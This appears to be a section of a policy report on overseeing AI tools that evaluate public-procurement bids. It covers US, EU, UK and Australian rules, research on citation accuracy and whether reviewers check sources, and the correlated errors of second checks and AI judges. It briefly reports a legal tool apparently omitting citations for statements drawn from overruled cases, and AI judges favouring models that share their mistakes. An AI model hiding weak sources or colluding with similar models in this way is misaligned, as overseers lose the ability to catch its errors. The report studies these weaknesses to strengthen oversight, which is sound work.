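Two OMB memoranda of 3 April 2025 set rules for AI itself. The first, M-25-21, covers how federal agencies use AI. It defines a use as "high-impact" when the system's output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. For those uses, agencies must test the system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train the people who operate it, and provide suitable human oversight and a way to appeal. They had a year to document their compliance.

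The second memorandum, M-25-22, covers how agencies buy AI and applies to solicitations issued at least 180 days after its publication. It tells agencies to protect government data and avoid becoming dependent on one supplier. Tillipman thinks the way agencies buy AI in practice undermines the memorandum. The largest civilian buying agency has signed government-wide agreements with leading AI companies, at below-market prices and on standard commercial terms. An agency that can get a tool almost free under such an agreement has little reason to negotiate separately for access to the tool's logs.

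Agencies decide for themselves whether a use of AI is high-impact. David Timm, a lawyer at Burr & Forman, thinks they are avoiding the label. He says few civilian agencies report AI in bid evaluation as high-impact, according to Defense One's *Did AI blow a $450M Army contract decision?*. Timm concludes that agencies have either not put the minimum safeguards in place or not told the public about them. The article includes no response from any agency, and the low count could also mean that few civilian agencies use AI this way.

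An agency could argue that the label doesn't apply. If the source selection authority really exercises independent judgement, the tool's output is arguably not a principal basis for the award, and losing a contract is usually a commercial setback that doesn't affect rights or safety. The opposing argument is that an award binds the government and can decide whether a company survives. If evaluators adopt the tool's draft with few changes, the strengths and weaknesses it lists for each proposal separate the winner from the loser.

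The answer therefore depends partly on how much officials rely on the tool in practice, which an agency may not know. An agency also has an incentive to assert that its officials judge independently, because it can then claim to satisfy the FAR while avoiding the testing and training that would help them exercise independent judgment.

Timm's complaint about disclosure matters whichever side is right about the definition, because a bidder that doesn't know a tool was involved will struggle to prove that the tool made a mistake. According to Defense One, the Defense Department has acknowledged using AI in several recent bid evaluations. In January 2026 GAO dismissed Salient CRGT's allegation that a defence agency had improperly used AI in place of its employees. Trax, the losing bidder in the White Sands case, alleges that the Army's records didn't show whether a person or a tool had assigned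 strengths to its rival.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 comes much closer to prescribing design features that keep human oversight effective. It divides duties between providers, who develop a system or put it on the market, and deployers, who use it. The duties below apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk.

| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it automatically records events throughout its lifetime |
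| 13 | Provider | Make the output interpretable, and supply instructions that cover accuracy, limitations, oversight measures and the logs |
| 14 | Provider, and deployer where the provider assigns it a measure | Ensure that people can understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it |

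Article 14 of the EU AI Act names automation bias and requires that the system enable the people overseeing it to remain aware of the risk. This is a modest demand, since a provider might try to meet it with an on-screen warning, and people who are aware of a bias may still follow it. The article sets no minimum rate for detecting errors, and a deployer can comply with Article 26 by appointing qualified staff who then approve everything.

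Article 14(5) contains the Act's only requirement that more than one person check a system's output. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, the deployer may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate. Separate verification matters because a second person who sees the first one's answer may simply agree with it.

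None of this obliges a city to buy a bid evaluation tool with logs or an override. Apart from certain safety components and regulated products, the high-risk systems are those listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services and benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

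Public procurement isn't on the list. The nearest entry concerns public authorities that assess whether individuals qualify for essential benefits and services, so it doesn't cover a boiler company seeking a contract. Public audit isn't listed either, so a tool like ODIS, which helps auditors check whether a procurement was lawful, also seems to fall outside the list.

Some tenders may be harder to classify. Annex III covers tools for recruiting or selecting people, and the award of a consultancy contract can depend on the CVs of the experts named in each bid. Scoring those CVs with a tool would be very similar to screening job applicants. A buyer could argue that it was choosing a company and did not plan to employ anyone, but relying on that argument without legal advice would be unwise.

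The duties do not yet apply, even to the listed uses. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

### EU procurement law and its proposed replacement

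Procurement law already requires European cities to keep records. Directive 2014/24/EU, the main law on public contracts, requires buyers to document their procedures well enough to justify their decisions and to keep that documentation for at least three years after the award. Rejected bidders can ask why they were rejected. The retention period is six times the AI Act's minimum for logs, and it applies whether or not the buyer used software. However, the directive doesn't specifically require buyers to record which version of a model produced a finding or what the reviewer changed.

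On 9 September 2026 the European Commission proposed a Public Procurement Act, COM(2026) 590, to replace this directive and two others with a single regulation. The proposal imposes no duties until the EU institutions adopt it, and the National Law Review says they aim to finish negotiating by the end of 2027. The publication's guide to the proposal describes connected national e-procurement systems, shared data spaces and an electronic eligibility service, but mentions no rules on AI evaluation or on human review of automated checks.

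The eligibility service could still change what reviewers have to check. The proposal follows the "once-only" principle, so companies should not have to resubmit the same document for every tender. If the city could confirm a boiler company's certificate in an official register, it would no longer need a language model to read a poor scan of it. The tool would then make fewer compliance findings and fewer errors, but a mistake in the register would affect every tender that relied on that entry.

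The negotiations could also reduce the records available to auditors. The National Law Review reports that the heads of Germany's state governments asked in October 2026 for fewer documentation and evidence duties. They wanted to cut bureaucracy in general and don't seem to have been concerned with AI.

### Advice in the UK and Australia

The United Kingdom has no single AI regulation and relies on existing laws for each sector (Markham, 2026). In *Procuring Trust*, Markham draws on the government's AI Playbook, which is guidance for public bodies, to make recommendations for buying any AI service. She recommends tests that reflect real operational use, control over updates and a plan for reviewing doubtful outputs. She also advises buyers to record what the tool will influence and, where relevant, what level of error is acceptable. A city that did this would have a figure for the tool's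 error rate, *e*, before its reviewers started work.

The law firm K&L Gates has published advice on Mondaq for local governments in Western Australia that use AI to assess tenders. The firm says suitably qualified people must be entirely responsible for the outcome. If someone challenges the decision, the council should be able to explain its reasoning independently of the tool, with records showing that the AI's output informed the result but didn't determine it. The firm also recommends telling bidders that the council may use AI, for transparency and fairness. One risk it lists is that bidders may tailor their responses to get a better assessment from the tool.

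K&L Gates also suggests that tender terms include a waiver of bidders' right to bring claims arising from the use of AI. The waiver would protect the council from lawsuits, but it would weaken oversight by discouraging complaints from bidders, who are most likely to know that a finding is wrong. A council that adopted it would have more reason to check findings carefully before the award.

The table compares these instruments, assuming that the system is high-impact under M-25-21 and high-risk under the AI Act. Its AI Act entries generally do not apply to bid evaluation, which is not usually high-risk. The table treats the FAR as binding on overrides because an official who could not depart from the tool's result could not exercise independent judgement, but no rule prescribes how the software should allow overrides.

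| Feature | FAR and *State Farm* | OMB's M-25-21, if high-impact | EU AI Act, if high-risk | EU procurement directive | UK and Australian advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link from each finding to its source | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Independent second check | Absent | Absent | Binding for remote biometric identification only | Absent | Absent |
| Abstention when uncertain | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
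| Automatic event log | Absent | Absent | Binding | Absent | Absent |
| Record of how AI output affected the award | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Advisory |
| Power to override | Binding | Binding | Binding | Absent | Advisory |
| Recorded reasons for the award | Binding | Absent | Absent | Binding | Advisory |
| Testing the tool before use | Absent | Binding | Binding | Absent | Advisory |

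## Source links and whether people check them

None of the laws and guidance compared above requires a bid evaluation tool to link its findings to the bids. Some tools, including ODIS, do so anyway, and Tillipman makes such links one of her four conditions. A link helps a reviewer catch a wrong finding only if the linked passage shows whether the finding is correct and the reviewer reads it. Studies, mostly of chatbots and search tools, have found that both happen less often than a buyer might hope.

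### How a tool attaches a source

The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software looks up relevant passages and gives them to a language model together with the question. In the boiler tender it would work roughly like this:

1. The software converts each bid to text and cuts it into short chunks. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, used chunks of 100 tokens, which are words or parts of words.
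2. It ranks the chunks by how well they match a question such as "Does the bidder hold valid liability insurance?" It can do this by counting shared words or by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Wallat and colleagues took the best 30 chunks by shared words, ranked them again with a second model and kept five.
3. The language model receives the question and those five chunks. It writes an answer and marks which chunk each statement is supposed to rest on.
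4. The software turns the marks into links that the reviewer can open.

Other tools write the answer first, then run a separate search for passages that resemble it and attach the closest matches as sources. The model may not have had access to those passages when it wrote the answer.

Each step can fail. If the scan of the insurance certificate on page 212 is poor, its chunk will contain garbled text and the search will probably miss it. The model then receives five chunks about other things and may report that the certificate is missing. On the screen, this looks like a finding about the whole bid, though it is based on only five short passages.

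### What the link leaves the reviewer to do

A link can lead to a whole document, a page or a highlighted span of text. The times in this table are invented to illustrate how much the choice could matter when there are 1,000 findings to check.

| The link leads to | What the reviewer still has to do | Assumed time per finding | Time for 1,000 findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A document | Search for the passage and read it | 3 minutes | 50 hours |
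| A page | Find the passage on the page and read it | 30 seconds | 8.3 hours |
| A highlighted span | Read the span and the text around it | 10 seconds | 2.8 hours |

An official with four hours for the whole tender could finish only if the source links highlighted the relevant text. Suppliers can already build this. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026) mentions a service from the AI company Anthropic that returns references accurate to the character. However, a highlight may narrow the reviewer's attention. If it covers only the words "insured up to €5 million", the reviewer could miss an exclusion for gas boilers two lines below.

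How quickly a person can check a finding also depends on what it claims. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an AI's explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the recommendation. Their main example is a maze. If a program claims that there is a way out, the user has to trust it or solve the maze, but if it draws the path, the user can check it in seconds.

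A highlighted sentence from a trusted source works the same way for a factual question, such as where Einstein was born, but works badly for a judgement. Fok and Weld describe an AI that wrongly labels a film review positive and highlights its praise for the special effects, although the reviewer ends up disappointed. Likewise, a link to a night rota may prove that one engineer is on duty without showing whether the overall staffing plan is weak.

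To support the theory, Fok and Weld list 29 comparisons from earlier experiments and check whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone. They did in all five cases where the explanation allowed verification. In the other 24, they did better in only three, and in those three people did just as well when shown only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. This fits the theory well, but five cases is few, and Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were public.

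A check may work in only one direction. If a maze-solving program draws a path through a wall, the user can see that the program made a mistake, but not whether the maze has an exit. Compliance findings have a similar problem. If a compliance tool reports "insurance certificate present, page 212", the reviewer can open the page and look. But if it reports "insurance certificate missing", there is no page to open, and the reviewer has to search the whole bid or trust the tool.

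This is a problem for procurement because "missing" is the finding most likely to eliminate a company. The tool could list the files it searched, the pages it could not read and the passages that most resembled a certificate. That would direct the reviewer to the badly scanned page, though checking the list would take much longer than reading a highlighted sentence.

Comparisons between bids also need more links. Fok and Weld imagine a user looking for the nearest of three exits from a maze. They expect that seeing the path to the recommended exit won't help much, but that seeing the shortest path to each exit will. By the same reasoning, an evaluator checking whether one company offers the fastest emergency response needs the relevant passage from each of the five bids.

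### Citation recall and precision

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two measures of how well citations support a text:

- Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support, counting only statements that need a source.
- Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they accompany.

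Suppose a tool summarises a boiler bid in ten statements with twelve citations. The citations fully support six statements, so recall is 6/10, or 60%. Nine of the citations support their statement, so precision is 9/12, or 75%. Liu and colleagues also calculate F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which here is 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60), or about 67%.

A buyer needs figures for both recall and precision because a tool could score well on either one and still cite poorly. It could achieve high recall but very low precision by citing every page of the bid after every sentence, or high precision by citing only the two or three facts it can easily match, which would leave most of the summary without a source.

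Citations that support only part of a statement are harder to count. For example, the statement "The bidder is insured and offers a 24-hour call-out" might have one citation for the insurance and another for the call-out. Liu and colleagues count both as supporting because together they support the whole statement. If the second citation were missing, they would not count the first.

*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a project on training AI research agents, uses a looser rule. A model judges each citation and accepts the passage if it supports some key points of the statement. If two of the three failed citations in the boiler summary had supported half of their statement, this rule would raise the summary's precision from 75% to 92% (11 of 12). Buyers should ask suppliers which rule produced a precision figure.

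The four statements without full support may still be true, in which case the reviewer has to find the evidence. The measures also don't cover anything the summary leaves out.

### How often citations support the text

Liu and colleagues tested four AI search engines in early 2023 on 1,450 questions each and asked people to grade the answers. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence. Answers that people found more helpful tended to have less accurate citations. Liu and colleagues suspect this was because some engines copied closely from their sources, which kept the citations accurate but made the answers less relevant.

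Those products are now dated, but specialised tools with curated databases had similar problems a year later. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested commercial legal research tools on more than 200 preregistered questions and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it made a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. LexisNexis, which makes Lexis+ AI, had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on more than one question in six, and Westlaw's tool on a third.

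The cited cases often existed and concerned the right subject. Westlaw's tool cited the Supreme Court decision *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the Court held. In another answer, it attributed a position to a court that was only describing the defendant's actions. A lawyer who checked only that the cases were real would have missed both errors.

A bid evaluation tool could easily make the second kind of mistake, because bidders often repeat the buyer's requirements before responding to them. If a bid quotes the requirement that "the contractor shall provide a 24-hour call-out" and then offers a service until 10 p.m., a tool could cite the quoted requirement as proof of compliance. The link would work and the page would contain the right words, but the bid would not meet the requirement.

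Magesh and colleagues also noticed that Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing that case. They suspect that the software added citations in a second step and left out any to cases it had flagged as bad law. This would remove the links from the statements that most needed checking. A procurement tool that hid low-quality sources, such as unreadable scans, could create the same problem.

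Researchers used a test called SourceCheckup to see whether the sources language models cited supported the models' medical statements. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on AI health misinformation, reports that even when models used retrieval and their links worked, the sources did not always fully support the answers.

Newer models still cite pages that don't support their claims. Onweller and colleagues at PricewaterhouseCoopers had 14 models write reports from web sources on 130 research questions. Software then opened every link, and a language model judged whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the claim. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to relevant pages. The share of claims that the pages supported ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.

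Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls (actions such as running a search) the models could make. When they raised the limit from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links stayed as relevant as before. The researchers think that models confuse facts from different sources when they have too many to combine.

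These scores may be somewhat harsh because the software applied a single citation at the end of a paragraph to all the uncited sentences before it, and the judge counted uncertain cases as failures. The researchers calibrated the judge by reviewing only 50 to 100 of its decisions. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites two other benchmarks with quite different results. Citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94% on DRBench, while the best system on DRACO scored 65% for citation quality. The questions and scoring rules differ, so the gap doesn't show which systems are better.

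A procurement tool may do better than any of these. It works with a fixed set of files and can check one requirement at a time, which is closer to the condition with two tool calls than to the one with 150. But even at 94% accuracy, 1,000 findings with one link each would include 60 bad links. Only 40 findings in the boiler tender are wrong, so many of the bad links would be attached to correct findings. A reviewer who took a bad link as proof of a bad finding would add errors. It is better to look for the right passage, but that again takes time.

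### Correct citations that didn't produce the answer

A citation can support a statement and still give a false impression of where the statement came from. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the cited passage both supports the statement and influenced the model when it wrote it. For example, a model asked for the capital of Germany probably learned the answer in training, so it may write "Berlin" from memory and then cite whichever of its passages contains the word. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation.

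The researchers tested for this in Command R+, a model that Cohere built to answer from documents. They first had the model answer questions from Wikipedia and took short cited phrases from its answers, usually two to four tokens long. They then added each phrase to another document, where it had no useful context, and asked the question again.

When the model repeated the phrase, it cited the altered document in 12% of cases if the document was random, 57% if the model had identified it as relevant but hadn't cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else. Wallat and colleagues infer that the model often chooses citations by matching words. That seems likely, but the experiment doesn't prove that 57% of the model's ordinary citations are unfaithful, because the researchers planted the matching words themselves. They tested only one model, from 2024, and could not observe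 how it reached its answers.

Fok and Weld think verifiability matters more than faithfulness when somebody has to make a single decision. If the finding is that the insurance certificate on page 212 is valid, a reviewer can check the page without knowing how the model arrived at the finding. If the certificate is valid, the finding is correct even if the model guessed.

Faithfulness matters more when a reviewer wants to know how far to trust the tool on other findings. Suppose the model has learned from old web pages that a well-known company holds a gas safety certificate, and it cites a page of the bid that mentions the certificate by name. Its finding will be correct until the certificate expires. A reviewer who assumed that the tool had read the expiry date would have no reason to worry about the next bid, although the tool might be ignoring dates. An auditor could test this by changing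 the date in a copy of the file and seeing whether the finding changed. The reasoning that language models write out before answering may also not reflect how they reached the answer.

### How often people open the source

In 2025 the Australian government published a report by the consultancy Deloitte Australia on automated penalties in the welfare system. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited research that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, in which it disclosed that it had used a language model, and refunded part of its roughly A$440,000 fee.

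Citations to nonexistent works were the easiest errors to catch, because anyone who searched for the titles would have found nothing. The references were available, but apparently nobody at the firm or the department checked them properly before publication. Errors take much longer to detect when the source is real but doesn't support the claim, as with the Supreme Court case in Westlaw's answer.

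Ordinary web users rarely follow citations either. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) uses browsing data from a panel of Google users. Only 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, Google's generated summary, led to a click on a source cited in it. Most people who search Google don't have to sign a decision based on the answer, so this figure is probably weak evidence of how often officials check sources.

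Asking people to judge an answer's accuracy helps get them to check its sources, but perhaps not much. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, had 12 students use nine chatbots and assess the accuracy of their answers. Both hovering over references and clicking on them were most frequent with ChatGPT, at about 22% and 12% of the time. The students were still satisfied with most of the chatbots. The sample was very small, and mouse movements don't show everything a person reads.

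Professionals may check the source without checking the statement. *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* draws on accounts from doctors in the United States and the Netherlands. Some judged an answer by gut feeling or by the reliability of the sources it named, and seeing a reputable source gave them a sense of security. Judging the source can expose a bad one, but it doesn't show whether a good one supports the claim. In procurement, every link leads to a bid or a tender document, so the reviewer learns almost nothing from the source's name.

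The presence of citations can itself increase trust. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions and rate their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. Participants saw zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the researchers replaced the real citations with random ones from other people's questions.

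People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but five citations increased trust no more than one did. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with valid ones. They checked citations in only 193 of 1,976 answers (about 10%), and a check meant hovering over the citation number to see the web address. When people checked random citations, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations.

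Lower trust was also associated with more checking, perhaps because doubt led people to check. If wrong findings look as convincing as right ones, reviewers will check them no more often, which is a problem for oversight. Ding and colleagues measured trust, not accuracy, so their experiment doesn't show whether citations made people accept more mistakes.

### Whether sources help people reject wrong answers

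*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring this. In a preregistered experiment, 308 American adults answered eight difficult yes-or-no style questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with an AI answer, and half of these answers were wrong. The researchers varied whether the answer included an explanation and whether it included three links, all to real and relevant web pages.

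The table converts their results into the detection and false override rates used for the boiler tender. An answer counts as overridden if a participant rejected it.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Detection rate | False override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% | 32.8% |
| Explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% |
| Sources | 31.8% | 26.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 23.1% | 20.1% |

Explanations made people agree with the AI more often whether it was right or wrong. Sources were more useful because, when they were shown, participants rejected more of the wrong answers and fewer of the right ones. The statistical test supports the claim that sources affected responses to right and wrong answers differently, but not necessarily each change on its own.

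Adding an explanation to the sources cancelled most of the gain in detection. But by the formula for errors removed, sources alone are the better choice for a buyer at these rates only if the tool is wrong more than about 43% of the time. With a more accurate tool, the combined version's lower false override rate outweighs its weaker detection. The rates would surely change if people knew the tool was usually right, but Kim and colleagues make the same general point about tools that are much more accurate than their users.

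Most participants, 189 of 308, never clicked on a source. When the AI was wrong, those who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links and didn't click. People chose whether to click, so the gap may partly reflect other differences between the two groups. Even those who clicked accepted 63% of the wrong answers, perhaps because the links led to whole web pages, such as the CIA's entry on Brazil, where participants had to find the relevant figure. Highlighting the relevant passage might have helped more, but the experiment didn't test that.

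Participants also took longer on a question when they opened a source, spending 2.11 minutes compared with 1.08 minutes when they didn't. An extra minute for each of 1,000 findings would add about 17 hours to the boiler evaluation.

Kim and colleagues found a source-clicking rate of 63.8% in a smaller study where 16 people thought aloud in front of a researcher, compared with 25.8% in the online experiment. The tasks differed in other ways, but people may well check more when somebody is watching. A city running the acceptance test that Abbasi and colleagues propose could therefore get an overly favorable result if the supplier's staff sat beside the evaluators.

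Participants sometimes caught mistakes without opening a source. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, alongside populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with these three answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when the explanation for a wrong answer was consistent. This suggests that a procurement tool should show the cited passage next to the finding. A reviewer who sees "call-out service until 10 p.m." directly under "24-hour call-out: met" can notice the problem without clicking on anything.

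For findings of this kind, the evidence partly supports those who want tools that officials can check. Good sources raised the detection rate by ten percentage points even though most people ignored them, and better links could plausibly raise it further. But participants with sources still accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers, so Green is right that an agency shouldn't count links as a safeguard until it has tested them with its own staff.

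Lobel's side could also use the results to divide the work. Reviewers could move quickly through "met" findings, which have the passage printed beside them, and use the time saved to search the bids for documents the tool reports as missing.

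## Independent second checks

If the tool wrongly reports that a certificate is missing from a long bid, a reviewer who searches the bid may miss it too. A second check gives the city another chance to find the mistake, but it helps much less if it tends to fail for the same reasons as the first.

### Which findings to check twice

Checking all 1,000 findings in the boiler tender a second time would use up much of the time the tool saves, so the city has to choose which ones to recheck. It should start with findings that would exclude a bidder, because a single mistake can end a company's bid. It should also recheck price totals, which directly affect the ranking and which ordinary software can add up with almost no effort. A weakness in a staffing plan should get a second check if it decides the outcome, which the city can find out by recalculating the ranking without it. The provisional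 winner's "met" findings on mandatory requirements also need a second check, since a wrong one could give the contract to a company that doesn't qualify.

There are several kinds of second check, and each could repeat the original mistake in its own way.

| Second check | Best suited to | How it could repeat the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculation by ordinary code | Price totals and scores | The code uses a figure that the tool misread |
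| Lookup in an official register | Certificates and company status | The lookup uses a wrong company number that the tool supplied |
| A different AI model | Findings that require reading | Both models misread the same scan or wording |
| A second person who sees the tool's answer | Findings with a clear source passage | The person accepts the tool's reading |
| A second person who doesn't see it | Exclusions and decisive weaknesses | Both the person and the tool misunderstand an ambiguous requirement |

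Code and registers are the most promising second checks where they apply, because they don't interpret prose. But they are only as independent as their inputs. If the tool reads a monthly fee of €4,150 as €4,750 and the code multiplies that figure by 36, the code will confirm a wrong total, so it should take the fee directly from the bidder's spreadsheet.

A person who hasn't seen the tool's answer has to search the bid from scratch, which takes longer than confirming a finding. The city could probably do this for a few dozen exclusions but not for 1,000 findings. The AI Act's two-person rule for biometric matches also depends on separate verification.

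### The arithmetic of shared errors

Let *p* be the share of the tool's wrong findings that the first check misses, and *q* the share that the second misses. If the two checks miss errors independently, both miss a share *pq*. In general, the share is

P(both miss) = pq + ρ√(p(1−p)q(1−q))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two checks' misses. It is zero if a miss by one check doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other, and positive if the checks tend to miss the same errors. The square root is the product of the two standard deviations. Multiplying it by ρ gives the covariance, which is the difference between the actual share and *pq*.

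The reviewer of the boiler tender misses half of the 40 wrong findings, so 20 survive. If a second check misses 30% of all wrong findings, and its misses are uncorrelated with the reviewer's (ρ = 0), 6 errors survive both checks. If the correlation is 0.4, about 9.7 survive, because the second check then misses 48% of the errors the reviewer missed.

Two checks can make correlated errors even if they have no contact with each other. Suppose there are 40 wrong findings, half of them on poor scans. The reviewer misses 80% of the errors on poor scans and 20% of the others, while the second check misses 50% and 10%. Overall, the reviewer misses 50% and the second check 30%, so if their misses were independent, an average of 6 errors would get past both. The average is instead 8.4, because both checks miss more errors on poor scans.

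A second check can also object to correct findings. If each check wrongly objects to 1% of the 960 correct findings, independently of the other, and the city changes a finding whenever either objects, it introduces about 19 new errors. Together with the errors that both checks miss, that makes 25.1 errors with ρ = 0 and 28.8 with ρ = 0.4, compared with 29.6 for the reviewer alone. This removes most of the second check's benefit. The city would do better to reopen the document after an objection and change the finding only if the document supports the objection.

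### Separately written programs

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the output that the majority of versions produce. Estimates of its reliability usually assumed that the versions would fail independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers ran every version on a million random cases. Six versions never failed, and even the worst succeeded more than 99% of the time. But two or more versions failed together in 1,255 cases, including two cases in which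 eight failed. If the failures had been independent, the versions' individual failure rates would predict only about 126 cases of shared failure.

The researchers had told the students not to discuss the project, and the common faults in the preliminary analysis all involved versions from both universities. Some parts of the problem were easy to get wrong. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student handled only one of these cases. Knight and Leveson concluded only that the method may be less reliable than the theory predicts, and they warned that their result might not extend to other programs.

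In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Of 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the entry test. At least two programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, against an expected 115. The most common mistake was to compute the circle passing through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them. Of 158 pairs of faulty programs from different coding agents, 87 failed on exactly the same cases.

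Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three that decided by majority. But one program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the single-program average, and two better programs can easily outvote it. Voting was much less effective against the mistake that many programs shared, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

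Ron and colleagues traced some failures to an ambiguous passage in the specification. Tender documents can cause the same problem. If a requirement says that an engineer must be "available at night", two checkers may both read this as "on site" when the city meant "on call". Adding a third checker may not help, but clearer wording would.

### Whether a different model is independent

A second model from another company may not provide an independent check, because it can make the same mistakes as the first. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company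 had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models, using a measure that adjusts for how often accurate models agree by chance. The researchers also had models mark one another's answers without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the test, with 51% right against 41%. Judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. This finding is a correlation, and the researchers measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions.

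Shared mistakes also make a second model a poor way to measure the tool's error rate. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overstates the accuracy of weaker models because it marks shared mistakes as correct. A city that estimated *e* by having a stronger model check the tool's answers could therefore get a figure that is too low.

More recent models have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

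*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) converts such correlations into an equivalent number of independent votes. For *k* judges with an average correlation of ρ̄, this number is k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ̄). *SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labelling products for online shops, uses the same formula. In the table below, a judge is a model with a particular prompt, so one model can count as more than one judge.

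| Study | Task | Judges | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Decide whether one sentence follows from another | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | Label products | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, smaller open models | Choose the better answer | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, leading models | Choose the better answer | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

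Suppose the city adds a second model to the boiler tender, with the same 4% error rate as the tool. If its errors were independent, it would repeat only 1.6 of the tool's 40 mistakes on average. With a correlation of 0.56, it would repeat about 23, and the reviewer would see two models agree on each of those wrong findings. The correlation comes from a different task, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how a second model could be right 96% of the time and still miss most of the errors it was added to catch.

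Adding more models doesn't reliably solve this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tests legal questions, which makes it closer to procurement than most of these studies. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 had the right answer. The *SynthAVE* panel did beat each of its members, so voting can help, but a buyer shouldn't assume it will.

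It is also hard to pick an independent model by looking at who made it. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Kohli found a much smaller difference, and the three most similar pairs came from different families. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) found that models with a common origin were no more likely to share errors than other models. The city would have to measure how much the models' errors overlap on findings with known answers. Kohli's estimates stabilized after about 200 items, which suggests that one or two old tenders might be enough if they contain enough mistakes.

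A weaker model may be more independent. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the leading models and smaller ones that anybody can download. However, the smaller models were right only about two thirds of the time. By the formula, a leading model and a smaller one would both be wrong in about 3.6% of cases, compared with 4.8% for two leading models. But the mixed pair would disagree in about 35% of cases, compared with 6% or 7% for the two leading models. Somebody would have to resolve those disagreements, and the leading model would be right in most of them.

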